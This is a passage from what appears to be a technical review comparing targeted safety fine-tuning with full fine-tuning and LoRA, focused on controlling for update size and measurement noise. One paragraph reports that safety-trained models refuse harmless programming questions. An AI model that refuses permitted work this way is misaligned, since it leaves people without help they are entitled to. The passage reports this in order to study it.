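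None of the five arms isolates the effect of the update's direction. Isolating it would require two more updates to the same weights, with the same length and the same resulting safety but different directions.

In the stretched edit, if the mask selects 1% of the weights, each of them has to move about ten times as far as under full fine-tuning. If reasoning survives this, that is strong evidence against the size explanation. A collapse would be weaker evidence for it, because moving a few weights that far might do damage that a spread-out update of the same length would not. Zhao and colleagues' ten-pass run, which reduced a model's general score to zero, was an uncontrolled version of this test.

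### Three ways to match distance

The simplest way is to stop early: measure the distance at regular intervals and keep the checkpoint closest to R. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a similar procedure for unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular facts, but it matches outcomes instead of distance. It tests each model every 20 or 40 steps and keeps the first checkpoint that meets three conditions:

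- accuracy on the facts to forget is at most 15%;
- accuracy on the facts to retain is at least 80% of its original value;
- perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, is at most 1.2 times its original value on a set of ordinary sentences.

The study fixed these limits before its reported runs, so nobody could choose them to favour one method. The weakness of early stopping is that the model may have kept its capabilities only because it learned little.

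Another way is to shrink the update after training. If full fine-tuning moved the weights by 5 and the targeted edit moved them by 1, multiplying the full update by 0.2 makes the distances equal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, rescaled updates this way, again to match outcomes. They mixed the weights from before and after unlearning, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, and chose the largest α that preserved a set share of the model's memory of other data. Their scores changed smoothly with α, whereas retraining with different settings often missed the target. But a shrunken update keeps its original direction, and training under a limit from the start might have found a better direction.

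Projection imposes the limit during training. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, apply this correction to each weight matrix after every step, where W₀ is the starting matrix and γ the radius:

W ← W₀ + (W − W₀) / max(1, ‖W − W₀‖ / γ)

With γ = 1, an update of length 2.5 is multiplied by 0.4 to bring it to length 1, and one of length 0.8 is left unchanged. Training then continues, so the update can change direction to fit the data better without exceeding length 1. This makes projection the best match for full fine-tuning inside the ball, although it isn't guaranteed to converge when used with Adam.

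A penalty on distance discourages movement without fixing how far the weights go, so it can't substitute for a hard limit. Gouk and colleagues tested image networks with an L2 penalty and with projection, which enforces a hard limit. On an aircraft recognition test, ResNet-101 scored 51.8% with no restraint, 60.2% with the penalty and 69.6% with projection. These scores measure performance on the new task, not retained abilities. But switching from the penalty to projection made about as much difference as adding the penalty, so two studies that both "limit distance" may not be comparable.

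### Layers and norms

Two updates can have the same total size but differ in every layer. Moving two layers by 3 and 4 gives the same total length as moving them by 5 and 0, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. *ASCENT* (2026) avoids this by giving its control runs the same Frobenius-norm budget in each block of the model. Searching for good limits by hand becomes impractical with many layers, so *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) learns them. Limits for a matched control are easier to set, because researchers can copy the distance that the targeted edit moved each layer.

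Giving full fine-tuning the same per-layer limits as the targeted edit also copies part of the targeting. If the targeted edit left ten layers untouched, full fine-tuning can't change those layers either. If both methods then preserved capabilities equally well, the result would show only that the choice of weights within each layer made no difference. To fully test whether the location of the changes matters, a study also needs a full fine-tuning run with a single limit on update size for the whole model.

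The choice of norm raises a similar problem. Besides the Frobenius norm, Gouk and colleagues tried the maximum absolute row sum, which is the largest total of absolute changes in any row of the matrix. An update with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) scores 4, and one with rows (0, 0) and (3, 4) scores 7, though both have a Frobenius norm of 5. Across their seven image datasets, projection with the row-sum norm ranked better on average than projection with the Frobenius norm.

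The choice of norm matters for edits to neurons, which can concentrate their changes in a few rows. An update confined to one row has ten times the row-sum norm of an update with the same Frobenius norm spread evenly over 100 rows. If we match the row sums instead, the spread-out update can have ten times the Frobenius norm. The size explanation does not specify a norm, so a result under one norm tests only one version of it.

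### Frontiers instead of single checkpoints

Two checkpoints are hard to rank when one is safer and the other is more capable. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when comparing two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent removed more of the unwanted knowledge, while negative preference optimization preserved more of everything else. After they scaled both updates so that the models retained the same amount of other knowledge, negative preference optimization performed better. They also found that variants of gradient ascent considered ineffective did well after careful tuning, so every arm of a comparison needs the same tuning effort.

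To compare the arms across a range of safety levels, we train each at several strengths, plot reasoning against the share of harmful answers, and discard any checkpoint that another from the same arm beats on both measures. The remaining checkpoints form that arm's frontier. If one arm's frontier is higher at every safety level, that arm preserves reasoning better. If the frontiers cross, the better arm depends on how safe the model has to be.

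The following numbers are invented to show how the verdict can flip.

| Run | Distance moved | Harmful answers (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| Targeted, default settings | 1 | 20 | 62 |
| Targeted, trained longer | 3 | 5 | 52 |
| Full, stopped early | 2 | 20 | 64 |
| Full, default settings | 5 | 5 | 56 |

With default settings, the targeted edit scores 6 points higher on capabilities than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning scores 2 points higher when both models answer 20% of harmful requests, and 4 points higher when both answer 5%. The targeted edit scored higher with default settings only because it had reduced harmful answers less. Full fine-tuning also changed the weights more in both matched comparisons, so the targeted edit's smaller update gave it no advantage.

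### How much of a gap is noise

A 2-point gap between benchmark scores may be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of n questions answered correctly. At 65% accuracy, that is 0.4 points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and about 9 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a score of 65% on AIME could be off by 17 points.

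Even that interval is approximate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For small tests, they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For 20 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 49% to 81%.

Giving both models the same questions makes the gap between their scores easier to measure precisely, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question cuts the standard error of the gap by about 30%. Even so, in Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes 969 questions, with a 5% false-positive rate. By the same formula, a 2-point gap needs about 2,200.

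Miller also calculates that the smallest detectable gap on a 198-question test is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The GPQA scores that Huang and colleagues reported for the safety tax are consistent with a test of that length. The 23-point drop in s1.1-32B's score after DirectRefusal is far too large to be noise. The 8-point drop in LIMO-32B's score after SafeChain is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. On its own, that drop is weak evidence that a model can lose reasoning ability without becoming safer.

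Random choices during answering add more variation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on tests of 30 or 40 questions. Training is random too, so each arm also needs several training runs.

Safety scores also need error bars because they can depend on which model does the judging. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 responses and traced 43.8% of the variance to the choice of judge. In the safety and ideology tests, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

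An error in measuring safety also distorts the capability comparison. In the invented example, full fine-tuning loses 8 points of reasoning as harmful answers fall from 20% to 5%, or about half a point for each one-point drop in harmful answers. At that rate, misjudging the harmful-answer rate by 4 points could create or erase a 2-point gap in reasoning.

### When incoherent answers count as unsafe

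A judge can also misclassify a damaged model as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets. They used LoRA with four combinations of rank and layers, trained for five passes over the data, and tested safety on 1,840 harmful prompts. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

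ARC is a dataset of multiple-choice science questions whose correct answers are single letters. Some models trained on it began to answer harmful prompts with single letters too, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. For the checkpoints with the best ARC accuracy, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen-3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen-3-8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute high scores on incoherent output to lost capability rather than lost safety. After Qwen-3-4B was trained on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, its measured rate was only 5.2%, so we can't correct for the problem by subtracting the same amount from every score.

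The choice of prompts and judge also changed the conclusions. Training Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics made it look safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench, one of the four prompt collections, but less safe on another. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of responses Llama Guard classified as harmful often fell during training, while the model complied with more requests according to a second judge.

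In a test that matches arms by safety score, such errors would pair the wrong checkpoints. If full fine-tuning damaged a model's language, Llama Guard might rate it unsafe, and the experimenters would then train it further and damage it more. A judge that looks only for compliance could make the opposite mistake and count nonsense as a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside every safety score. A matched test could go further and exclude incoherent checkpoints, using a perplexity limit set in advance like the one in *Compared to What?*

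## Experiments that train equal numbers of parameters

Qi and colleagues tested Safety Enhancement Tuning on three models that had received no safety training. One run trained the 1% of weights with the highest safety scores, a control run trained a random 1%, and another trained the 1% ranked highest by Zhao and colleagues' SN-Tune.

Training used 800 examples in batches of eight, or 100 iterations. The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench after training on CB-Safety, a dataset that pairs harmful requests with refusals.

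| Weights trained | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Llama3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.4 | 55.1 | 41.2 |
| random 1% | 61.2 | 46.2 | 32.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 31.8 | 23.4 | 18.4 |
| top 1% by SN-Tune's rule | 29.7 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| top 1% by Qi and colleagues' score | 7.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| all | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

On Llama3-8B, training the selected weights achieved 97% of the reduction from full fine-tuning, while training random weights achieved 23%. With 400 requests, the 27-point gap between the two is far too large to be sampling error. Qi and colleagues also found that disturbing the selected weights weakened refusals much more than disturbing random ones.

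These attack success rates come from the paper's results tables. The paper's discussion of mask sizes gives different values for what should be the same runs. For Llama3-8B, it gives 9.1% for the selected weights and 35.0% for the random ones. For the selected weights of Qwen2.5-14B, it gives 10.1%, which the results table lists under a different test, WildJailbreak. Whichever values are right, training the selected weights results in much lower attack success rates than training random ones.

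GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 5, for full compliance. An answer with explicitly prohibited content could get a 4 and count as safe, so some of the improvement may come from answers that became less complete but were still harmful.

### What the random run leaves open

The random run may have had an unsuitable learning rate. Qi and colleagues report a single rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for all their fine-tuning except the LoRA methods, which used a higher one. Xu and Zhang's even sparser random masks needed much higher rates to come close to matching full fine-tuning. So a random 1% of Llama3-8B could probably learn to refuse much more reliably than it did in 100 iterations. The experiment shows that targeting produces more safety per trained weight and per training step, but not that the other weights are unable to learn safety.

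The experiment also provides little evidence about capabilities, because Qi and colleagues give no capability scores for the random run. They measured school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval) only for the original model, full fine-tuning and the targeted edit. Full fine-tuning lowered the scores, with a marked drop in mathematics on Llama3-8B, while the targeted edit left them almost unchanged.

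Those scores would be hard to interpret anyway. If the model still answers 32.7% of harmful requests after a random edit, it has learned little, so its mathematics scores would probably be intact too. We would need to train the randomly chosen weights until attack success fell to 5.2%, then test mathematics.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is better matched on safety. Across three models, two training sets and two tests, the fully fine-tuned model was always safer, but only by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The targeted edit's slightly smaller safety gain can therefore explain little of how well it preserved capabilities.

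Qi and colleagues measured safety on base models, where the methods' scores closely matched, but capabilities on instruction-tuned versions, which already refused most HarmBench requests. They don't report how safe each method made the instruction-tuned versions. If those safety levels also matched, weaker safety training doesn't explain why the targeted edit preserved more capability.

Update size would remain a possible explanation, since Adam probably moved the model much farther when it trained all the weights. The selected and random runs probably moved it by more similar distances, but Qi and colleagues did not measure the distance in any run.

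### Edits to selected neurons

Other targeted edits, such as SN-Tune and *NeST*, train neurons instead of scattered weights. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for models that take images and audio as well as text. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to the user's opinion whether or not it is right. None of the four studies reports how far the weights moved.

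| Study | Neurons selected | Amount trained | Random neurons trained? | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | those whose removal shifts internal representations on every harmful query | about 0.5% of parameters | no | original model, targeted edit, one rival method |
| *NeST* | those whose activity best predicts that a prompt is harmful | 0.4 million parameters on average | no | original model, targeted edit |
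| Yu and colleagues | those highly active on harmful inputs of all three kinds but not on harmless ones | under 0.05% of parameters | yes | original model, targeted edit, several rival methods |
| O'Brien and colleagues | those that weigh most in a detector of sycophantic answers | about 3% of neurons in the MLP layers | no | none |

Of the four, only Yu and colleagues train a random control. It is stricter than Qi and colleagues' control because it has the same number of neurons in each layer as the targeted edit. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the average attack success rate on their main benchmark fell from 29.1% to 4.6% when they trained the selected neurons and to 21.0% when they trained random ones. On a second model, VITA-1.5, it fell from 27.7% to 1.6% with selected neurons and to 17.9% with random ones. Both runs used the settings chosen for the selected neurons, so the random neurons may again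 have been undertrained.

In the same experiment, full fine-tuning did worse than the targeted edit, at 7.3% on Qwen and 7.0% on VITA. Since full fine-tuning can make every update that a targeted edit can, the training settings are the more likely cause. The targeted edit's learning rate was 2,000 times higher on Qwen (10⁻⁴ versus 5 × 10⁻⁸) and 30 times higher on VITA. Full fine-tuning also used smaller batches, so it took ten times as many steps per pass over the same data.

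We can't calculate from these settings how far each method moved the weights, because the targeted edit trains LoRA's two factors instead of the weights themselves. But a targeted edit with a much higher learning rate is not necessarily a smaller change than full fine-tuning, and it may even have moved the model farther.

The targeted edit did not lower the capability scores. On OmniBench, which tests reasoning across text, images and sound, Qwen went from 48.0 to 49.5 and VITA from 35.7 to 36.7. Yu and colleagues give no such scores for full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA or the random neurons, but they do for two other defences that train LoRA throughout the language model. Qwen's OmniBench score rose slightly under both, to 48.9 and 48.6, though its score on a second test fell by about three points. So on these benchmarks there was little capability loss for targeting to prevent.

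Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that general ability should survive. It relies on a bound for a single small step, much like Shi and colleagues' bound. The bound is small if the step is short, as the size explanation requires, or if general tasks are insensitive to the selected neurons, as the targeting explanation requires. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the step's length or the tasks' sensitivity, so their bound fits both explanations.

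#### The same neurons with more training

Zhao and colleagues compared SN-Tune with circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful outputs. On Vicuna-13B, SN-Tune cut the average attack success rate from 93.5% to 3.0% and raised the average capability score from 48.8 to 50.7. Circuit breakers did nearly as well, with an attack success rate of 5.3% and a capability score of 49.7. On Llama2-7B-Base, circuit breakers left the attack success rate at 90.5%, so we can't use the unchanged capability score in that run to judge whether making a model safer reduces its capabilities.

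Capability also stayed roughly level when Zhao and colleagues varied the number of training documents, which they credit mainly to the small number of neurons they train. But the ten-pass run on Llama2-7B-Base and the runs at higher learning rates trained the same neurons as the successful one-pass run, and all ended with a general score of zero. Training only a small number of weights is therefore not enough to protect a model.

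*NeST*'s results are similar, although the loss is much smaller. *NeST* trains on about 19,000 examples for five passes, compared with SN-Tune's single pass through 50 documents. Across ten text models, it lowered the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%, close to the 1.0% of full fine-tuning. Average accuracy fell only slightly on GSM8K, from 61.2% to 60.3%, but it fell from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a science test, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The longer targeted edit therefore did reduce some capabilities. Full fine-tuning may have reduced them more, but the paper gives no capability scores for it, so the two methods' losses can't be compared even though they reached similar safety.

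In *NeST*, the number of trained parameters also understates how many weights change, because groups of neurons share their updates. Letting each of the same neurons change independently raised the average number of trained parameters from 0.4 million to 5.3 million. So in the standard version, 0.4 million trained parameters alter about 5.3 million weights. If 13 neurons each receive the same change of length 1, the whole update has length √13, or about 3.6.

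#### Rival selection rules

Two targeted edits that train the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how safe they leave a model. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training the 1% of weights chosen by SN-Tune's rule left Llama3-8B answering 17.0% of harmful requests, barely better than LoRA and more than three times the rate with their own selection. In *NeST*'s comparison, SN-Tune made models less safe on average, raising attack success from 44.5% without treatment to 50.4%.

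The average in that last result fell from 17.0% to 11.2% when Llama Guard replaced Qwen3Guard as the judge. SN-Tune's reported success therefore seems sensitive to the prompts, the training settings and the grading, and a single good score for one targeted edit shouldn't be taken as evidence for targeting in general.

The sycophancy study gives even less support. O'Brien and colleagues trained about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their loss function penalizes KL divergence from the original model, and this penalty could itself preserve capabilities, whichever parameters are trained. The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer on three sets of questions.

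| Questions about | Gemma-2-2B before (%) | after (%) | Gemma-2-9B before (%) | after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language processing research | 91.26 | 50.00 | 98.59 | 83.36 |
| philosophy | 90.35 | 50.15 | 98.71 | 60.81 |
| politics | 50.22 | 79.60 | 74.20 | 86.13 |

Sycophancy fell on two sets and rose on the third. The smaller model's scores of almost exactly 50% are also suspicious, since choosing between the two answers at random would give the same score. A test of general ability could have shown whether the model was still answering sensibly, but O'Brien and colleagues did not report one. They warn that training only a few neurons makes it easy to train too much and cause catastrophic forgetting.

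They also selected neurons with a second detector, trained on the model's raw internal activity instead of a sparse version of it. Those neurons gave broadly similar results and did better on several tests of the larger model. The exact choice of neurons may not have mattered much, but only a control with randomly chosen neurons could show whether any choice would have worked.

### Protecting safety instead of reasoning

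Qi and colleagues' second set of experiments comes closer to a fair comparison. They took models that were already fairly safe and trained them on a new skill, which often undoes some of a model's safety training. Their method, Safety Preserving Adaptation, reverses the mask by training the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores and freezing the rest. The control trains a random 10%.

The table shows the results for training on GSM8K.

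| Model | Weights trained | GSM8K accuracy (%) | HarmBench attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | none | 71.1 | 15.0 |
| Llama3-8B | random 10% | 77.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama3-8B | lowest-scoring 10% | 78.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 73.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | random 10% | 79.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | lowest-scoring 10% | 79.8 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 74.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | random 10% | 80.9 | 23.7 |
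| Qwen2.5-14B | lowest-scoring 10% | 81.3 | 13.1 |

Here, training randomly chosen weights taught the models the new task, so the main objection to the earlier random run doesn't apply. Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with news classification and medical questions. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the two methods' scores on the new task differed by at most 0.7 points. But the random edits raised attack success by 8.8 to 11.4 points, while the targeted edits raised it by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

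The average rise in attack success was about 12 times as large for the random edits. If the rise is proportional to the squared length of the update, the random weights would have had to move about 3.5 times as far to explain this difference. The estimate is crude because attack success may not follow the squared length. Still, so large a difference in distance seems unlikely, because both kinds of edit trained the same number of weights at the same learning rate and made almost the same gain on the new task. This is good evidence that the choice of weights can affect what a model forgets.

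Safety Preserving Adaptation picks the weights that matter least for the ability it is meant to protect, whereas Safety Enhancement Tuning picks those that matter most for the ability it is meant to teach. Because the latter's score contains no information about reasoning, targeted safety edits may not protect reasoning in the same way. The equivalent would be a safety edit confined to weights with low scores for reasoning.

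Zhao and colleagues' variant that skips neurons important on Wikipedia text is a step in that direction, but they used it to protect safety too. Llama2-7B-Chat's harmful score was zero before training on GSM8K. After training, it was 41.0 with no special preparation and 26.0 with the variant, at about the same mathematical accuracy. They attribute the remaining damage to a shortage of safety neurons that don't overlap with the neurons for general language. Such overlap would also limit how well a safety edit could avoid disturbing general ability.

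### Where the safety neurons are

Different searches have found safety weights in different parts of the model, whereas they should roughly agree if one small set of weights controlled safety. Zhao and colleagues found most safety neurons in the attention layers, which move information between words (77% in Llama2-7B-Chat), and traced safety mainly to the early part of the model. In dense models, Qi and colleagues found many of the highest-scoring weights in the middle layers, in both attention and the MLP layers, which process each word position separately. Yu and colleagues found theirs in the middle and later layers, but they searched only the MLPs, as *NeST* did.

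These studies used different models and definitions, so some disagreement is to be expected. But three of the four methods produced large safety gains under their own tests while training different parts of the network, and the fourth, SN-Tune, did so in its original study. A model may have many places where a small edit can teach it to refuse. In that case, evidence that an edit works at the chosen place is not evidence that the place is special. (Safety might also depend on particular directions that run through many neurons, which a search for neurons would miss.)

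Researchers who edit facts in language models met this problem earlier. They often look for a fact with causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability it assigns to the right answer, here 0.923 for Seattle.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001.
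3. They copy the original internal representation from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and see how much of the probability returns.

The layers that restore the most probability supposedly hold the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether those are also the best layers to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing a single MLP layer, and repeated this at nine layers.

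Causal tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At the layer that the editing method normally uses, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there more strongly, with a correlation of −0.13. Hase and colleagues then redesigned the editing task in four ways to bring it closer to what tracing measures, but tracing still added at most 3.2% to the explained variance.

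Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance between layers probably comes from that one poor layer. The 94.7% is therefore weak evidence that location is decisive. The edit worked at most layers, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the edit worked, rather than whether it left everything else intact. But they report that their result also holds for other measures, including how little an edit changes the model's answers about similar subjects. A method can thus find components that affect a behaviour without finding the best ones to train.

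### A better way to find the place

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with this criticism of causal tracing but argue that other ways of choosing where to edit do help. Causal tracing ranks a component by its effect on the model's final answer. That can pick out components that only turn an already retrieved fact into an answer, so editing them leaves the fact itself in the model. Guo and colleagues instead look for the layers that retrieve the fact.

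For facts about athletes, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal activity to predict the athlete's sport. They selected the MLP layers where the classifier's accuracy rose sharply, since these layers add the information. They then used gradient descent to replace the athletes' sports with wrong ones in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and ran similar experiments on a more varied set of facts.

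Guo and colleagues used more thorough controls than most of the safety studies did. They gave the retrieval layers, the components chosen by tracing, and a random set of components the same number of trainable parameters. They also trained random MLP layers, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. The MLP controls matter because the retrieval layers are all MLPs, and training any MLPs might have worked just as well.

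Guo and colleagues found that editing the retrieval layers gave the best balance between changing the chosen facts and preserving general ability, measured with MMLU. These edits also held up better when they rephrased the prompts as multiple-choice questions, or retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. They report that their conclusions hold against all the controls. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

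The results therefore depended on the selection rule, even when the edits were targeted and trained equal numbers of parameters. This matters for safety edits because Qi and colleagues' score also ranks weights by their effect on the final answer, whereas *NeST* selects neurons whose internal activity distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the result for facts also holds for refusals, a mask that produces refusals efficiently could still be a poor choice for making them robust or for preserving other abilities.

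Guo and colleagues' training loss also includes terms for keeping other facts and predicting ordinary text. Every run used these terms, so they can't by themselves explain why the retrieval layers did better than the controls, whereas a difference in how far the weights moved could. The paper describes a comparison that controls for edit size by masking weights, but it presents the result as a gain in parameter efficiency, so "size" there seems to mean the number of weights changed.

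## Low-rank adaptation as a test case

LoRA usually reduces a model's general ability less than full fine-tuning does. It restricts the rank of each update and the layers that can change, but not the update's size, measured by its norm. If LoRA's advantage disappears once its updates grow large, that supports the size explanation. If the advantage remains when the two methods' updates are equally large, the restrictions on rank or layers must be protecting the model.

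The length depends on the training settings. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the first step of each method under plain gradient descent. For a weight matrix with gradient G and a learning rate η, the steps are:

- full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG
- LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

A starts as the random matrix A₀, and B starts at zero. Multiplying by A₀ᵀA₀ keeps only the part of the gradient that acts on r random input directions. The factor (α/r)² affects only the length, so doubling α makes the first step four times as long, though only about twice as long under Adam. A higher learning rate or a longer run also lengthens the update, so a rank-1 LoRA update can be longer than a full-rank one.

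### Safety training of reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the safety tax experiment with LoRA. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and the revised version adds a Llama model with 8 billion. They trained each model on DirectRefusal, either with full fine-tuning for five passes or with LoRA for ten, and tested a checkpoint after every pass. LoRA had rank 4 and changed only the MLP layers. Llama Guard 3 judged the models' answers to 310 harmful requests. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming sets HumanEval and MBPP, and the models answered each question eight times.

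Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. The best LoRA checkpoints of the 7B model matched or slightly beat the original on AIME and programming, and did slightly worse on GPQA. Their safety scores were about 3 points below those of the fully fine-tuned model. If about 95% of the answers were safe, this gap would be less than two standard errors on 310 requests, so it may be due to chance. The 14B model became about as safe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning and lost a little reasoning ability. The pattern was the same on a second set of harmful requests.

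Weaker safety training therefore explains little of LoRA's advantage here, unlike in Xie and colleagues' QLoRA run, where the model stayed unsafe.

Some of the damage full fine-tuning appears to do may be refusal rather than lost ability. The standard code for running the programming tests begins each answer with a line that introduces a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line because it led fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would often have refused. They suspect the line explains the high programming scores in an earlier study of such models. If so, a model can keep much of its programming skill and still score badly because it refuses harmless questions. LoRA's higher scores may partly reflect fewer refusals.

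The comparison also doesn't control for update size. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the paper doesn't report how far either moved the weights. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) searched for the best learning rate for each method on Llama-2-7B. LoRA's best rates were often between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times those of full fine-tuning. By that standard, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a low rate for LoRA and a high one for full fine-tuning, which may have made the full update larger and more damaging than necessary.

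Training length has the opposite effect. LoRA trained for twice as many passes, and on the 7B model it used half the batch size, so there it took about four times as many steps (assuming gradients weren't accumulated across batches). We can't tell from the settings which update was larger. The plots show full fine-tuning after each pass, which partly tests the effect of stopping early, but a run at a tenth of the learning rate would be a better control.

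### Rank, layers and scaling

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also varied the rank on the 14B model. Reasoning performance fell very little between ranks 1 and 8, then noticeably at rank 64, especially on GPQA. Safety was also worse at rank 64 than at rank 4, but full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, was safer than rank 64. They suspect that intermediate ranks are hard to optimize.

Another possible explanation is that the rank-64 safety run did badly because of its scaling rather than its rank. α stayed at 16 throughout, so the multiplier α/r fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues found that high-rank LoRA learns much better when α grows with the rank, and they recommend α = 2r. At rank 256, an α of 512 did better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried.

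We can estimate how the update's length changed with rank. Suppose Adam moves each entry of B equally far in every run, and the rows of A stay close to their random starting values. The r pieces of BA are then nearly perpendicular, so the length of BA grows with √r. Since the update is BA multiplied by α/r, its length is proportional to α/√r. With α fixed, the rank-64 update would be only an eighth as long as the rank-1 update, yet it damaged reasoning more. That would count against the size explanation, but the estimate is rough and ignores most of what happens during training.

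Applying LoRA to both the attention and MLP layers made no clear difference compared with applying it to the MLP layers alone. At least in these runs, the attention layers did not have to be excluded from a rank-4 update to preserve capabilities.

### A theorem about excess rank

The revised paper offers a theory of why high ranks might hurt. Xue and Mirzasoleiman study a linear model with a single weight matrix W and two tasks, which we can think of as reasoning and safety. Each task has a correct matrix Θ. Its inputs contain a signal, which lies in a subspace V, and some noise outside V. The average squared error is

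L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²

where P projects onto V, and s² and σ² are the variances of the signal and the noise. The first term measures errors on the signal. The second penalizes any response to noise.

The model starts at the correct matrix for reasoning, Θ_base. The theory assumes that the reasoning and safety subspaces are perpendicular, and that the tasks are scaled so that ignoring the signal entirely gives the same loss, C, in each. Training on the safety task then has three possible outcomes.

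1. Full fine-tuning ends at the correct matrix for safety, Θ_ft. The reasoning weights respond only to inputs that are noise in the safety data, so training removes them. The reasoning loss rises to at least C.
2. LoRA with too low a rank can't learn the safety task. Its safety loss is at least C(1 − r/d_ft), where d_ft is the intrinsic dimension of Θ_ft.
3. LoRA with a rank r at or above the rank of Θ_ft, written r_ft, learns the safety task. It spends the excess rank on deleting the strongest directions in the reasoning matrix, which slightly lowers the safety loss. The reasoning loss is at most about C(r − r_ft)/d_base, where d_base is the intrinsic dimension of Θ_base.

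The intrinsic dimension of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. It roughly counts the matrix's directions, giving weak ones less weight. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), it is 25/16, or about 1.6. The third result also requires very weak noise and requires every direction needed for safety to matter more to the safety loss than the strongest reasoning direction does.

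Suppose reasoning uses 100 directions of strength 1 and safety uses one direction of strength 1. A rank-4 LoRA update uses one direction for safety and the other three to delete reasoning directions, which removes 3% of the reasoning matrix by squared length. The table shows the results when each method trains to its minimum, ignoring the small noise terms. The lengths follow from the final matrices in the proof.

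| Training | Length of update | Reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 2 | 0.03C |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 8 | 0.63C |
| full fine-tuning | 10.05 | C |

The reasoning loss is proportional to the update's squared length beyond what safety requires. In this model, the size explanation therefore fits as well as a rank-based one. The theorem does not compare updates of equal length.

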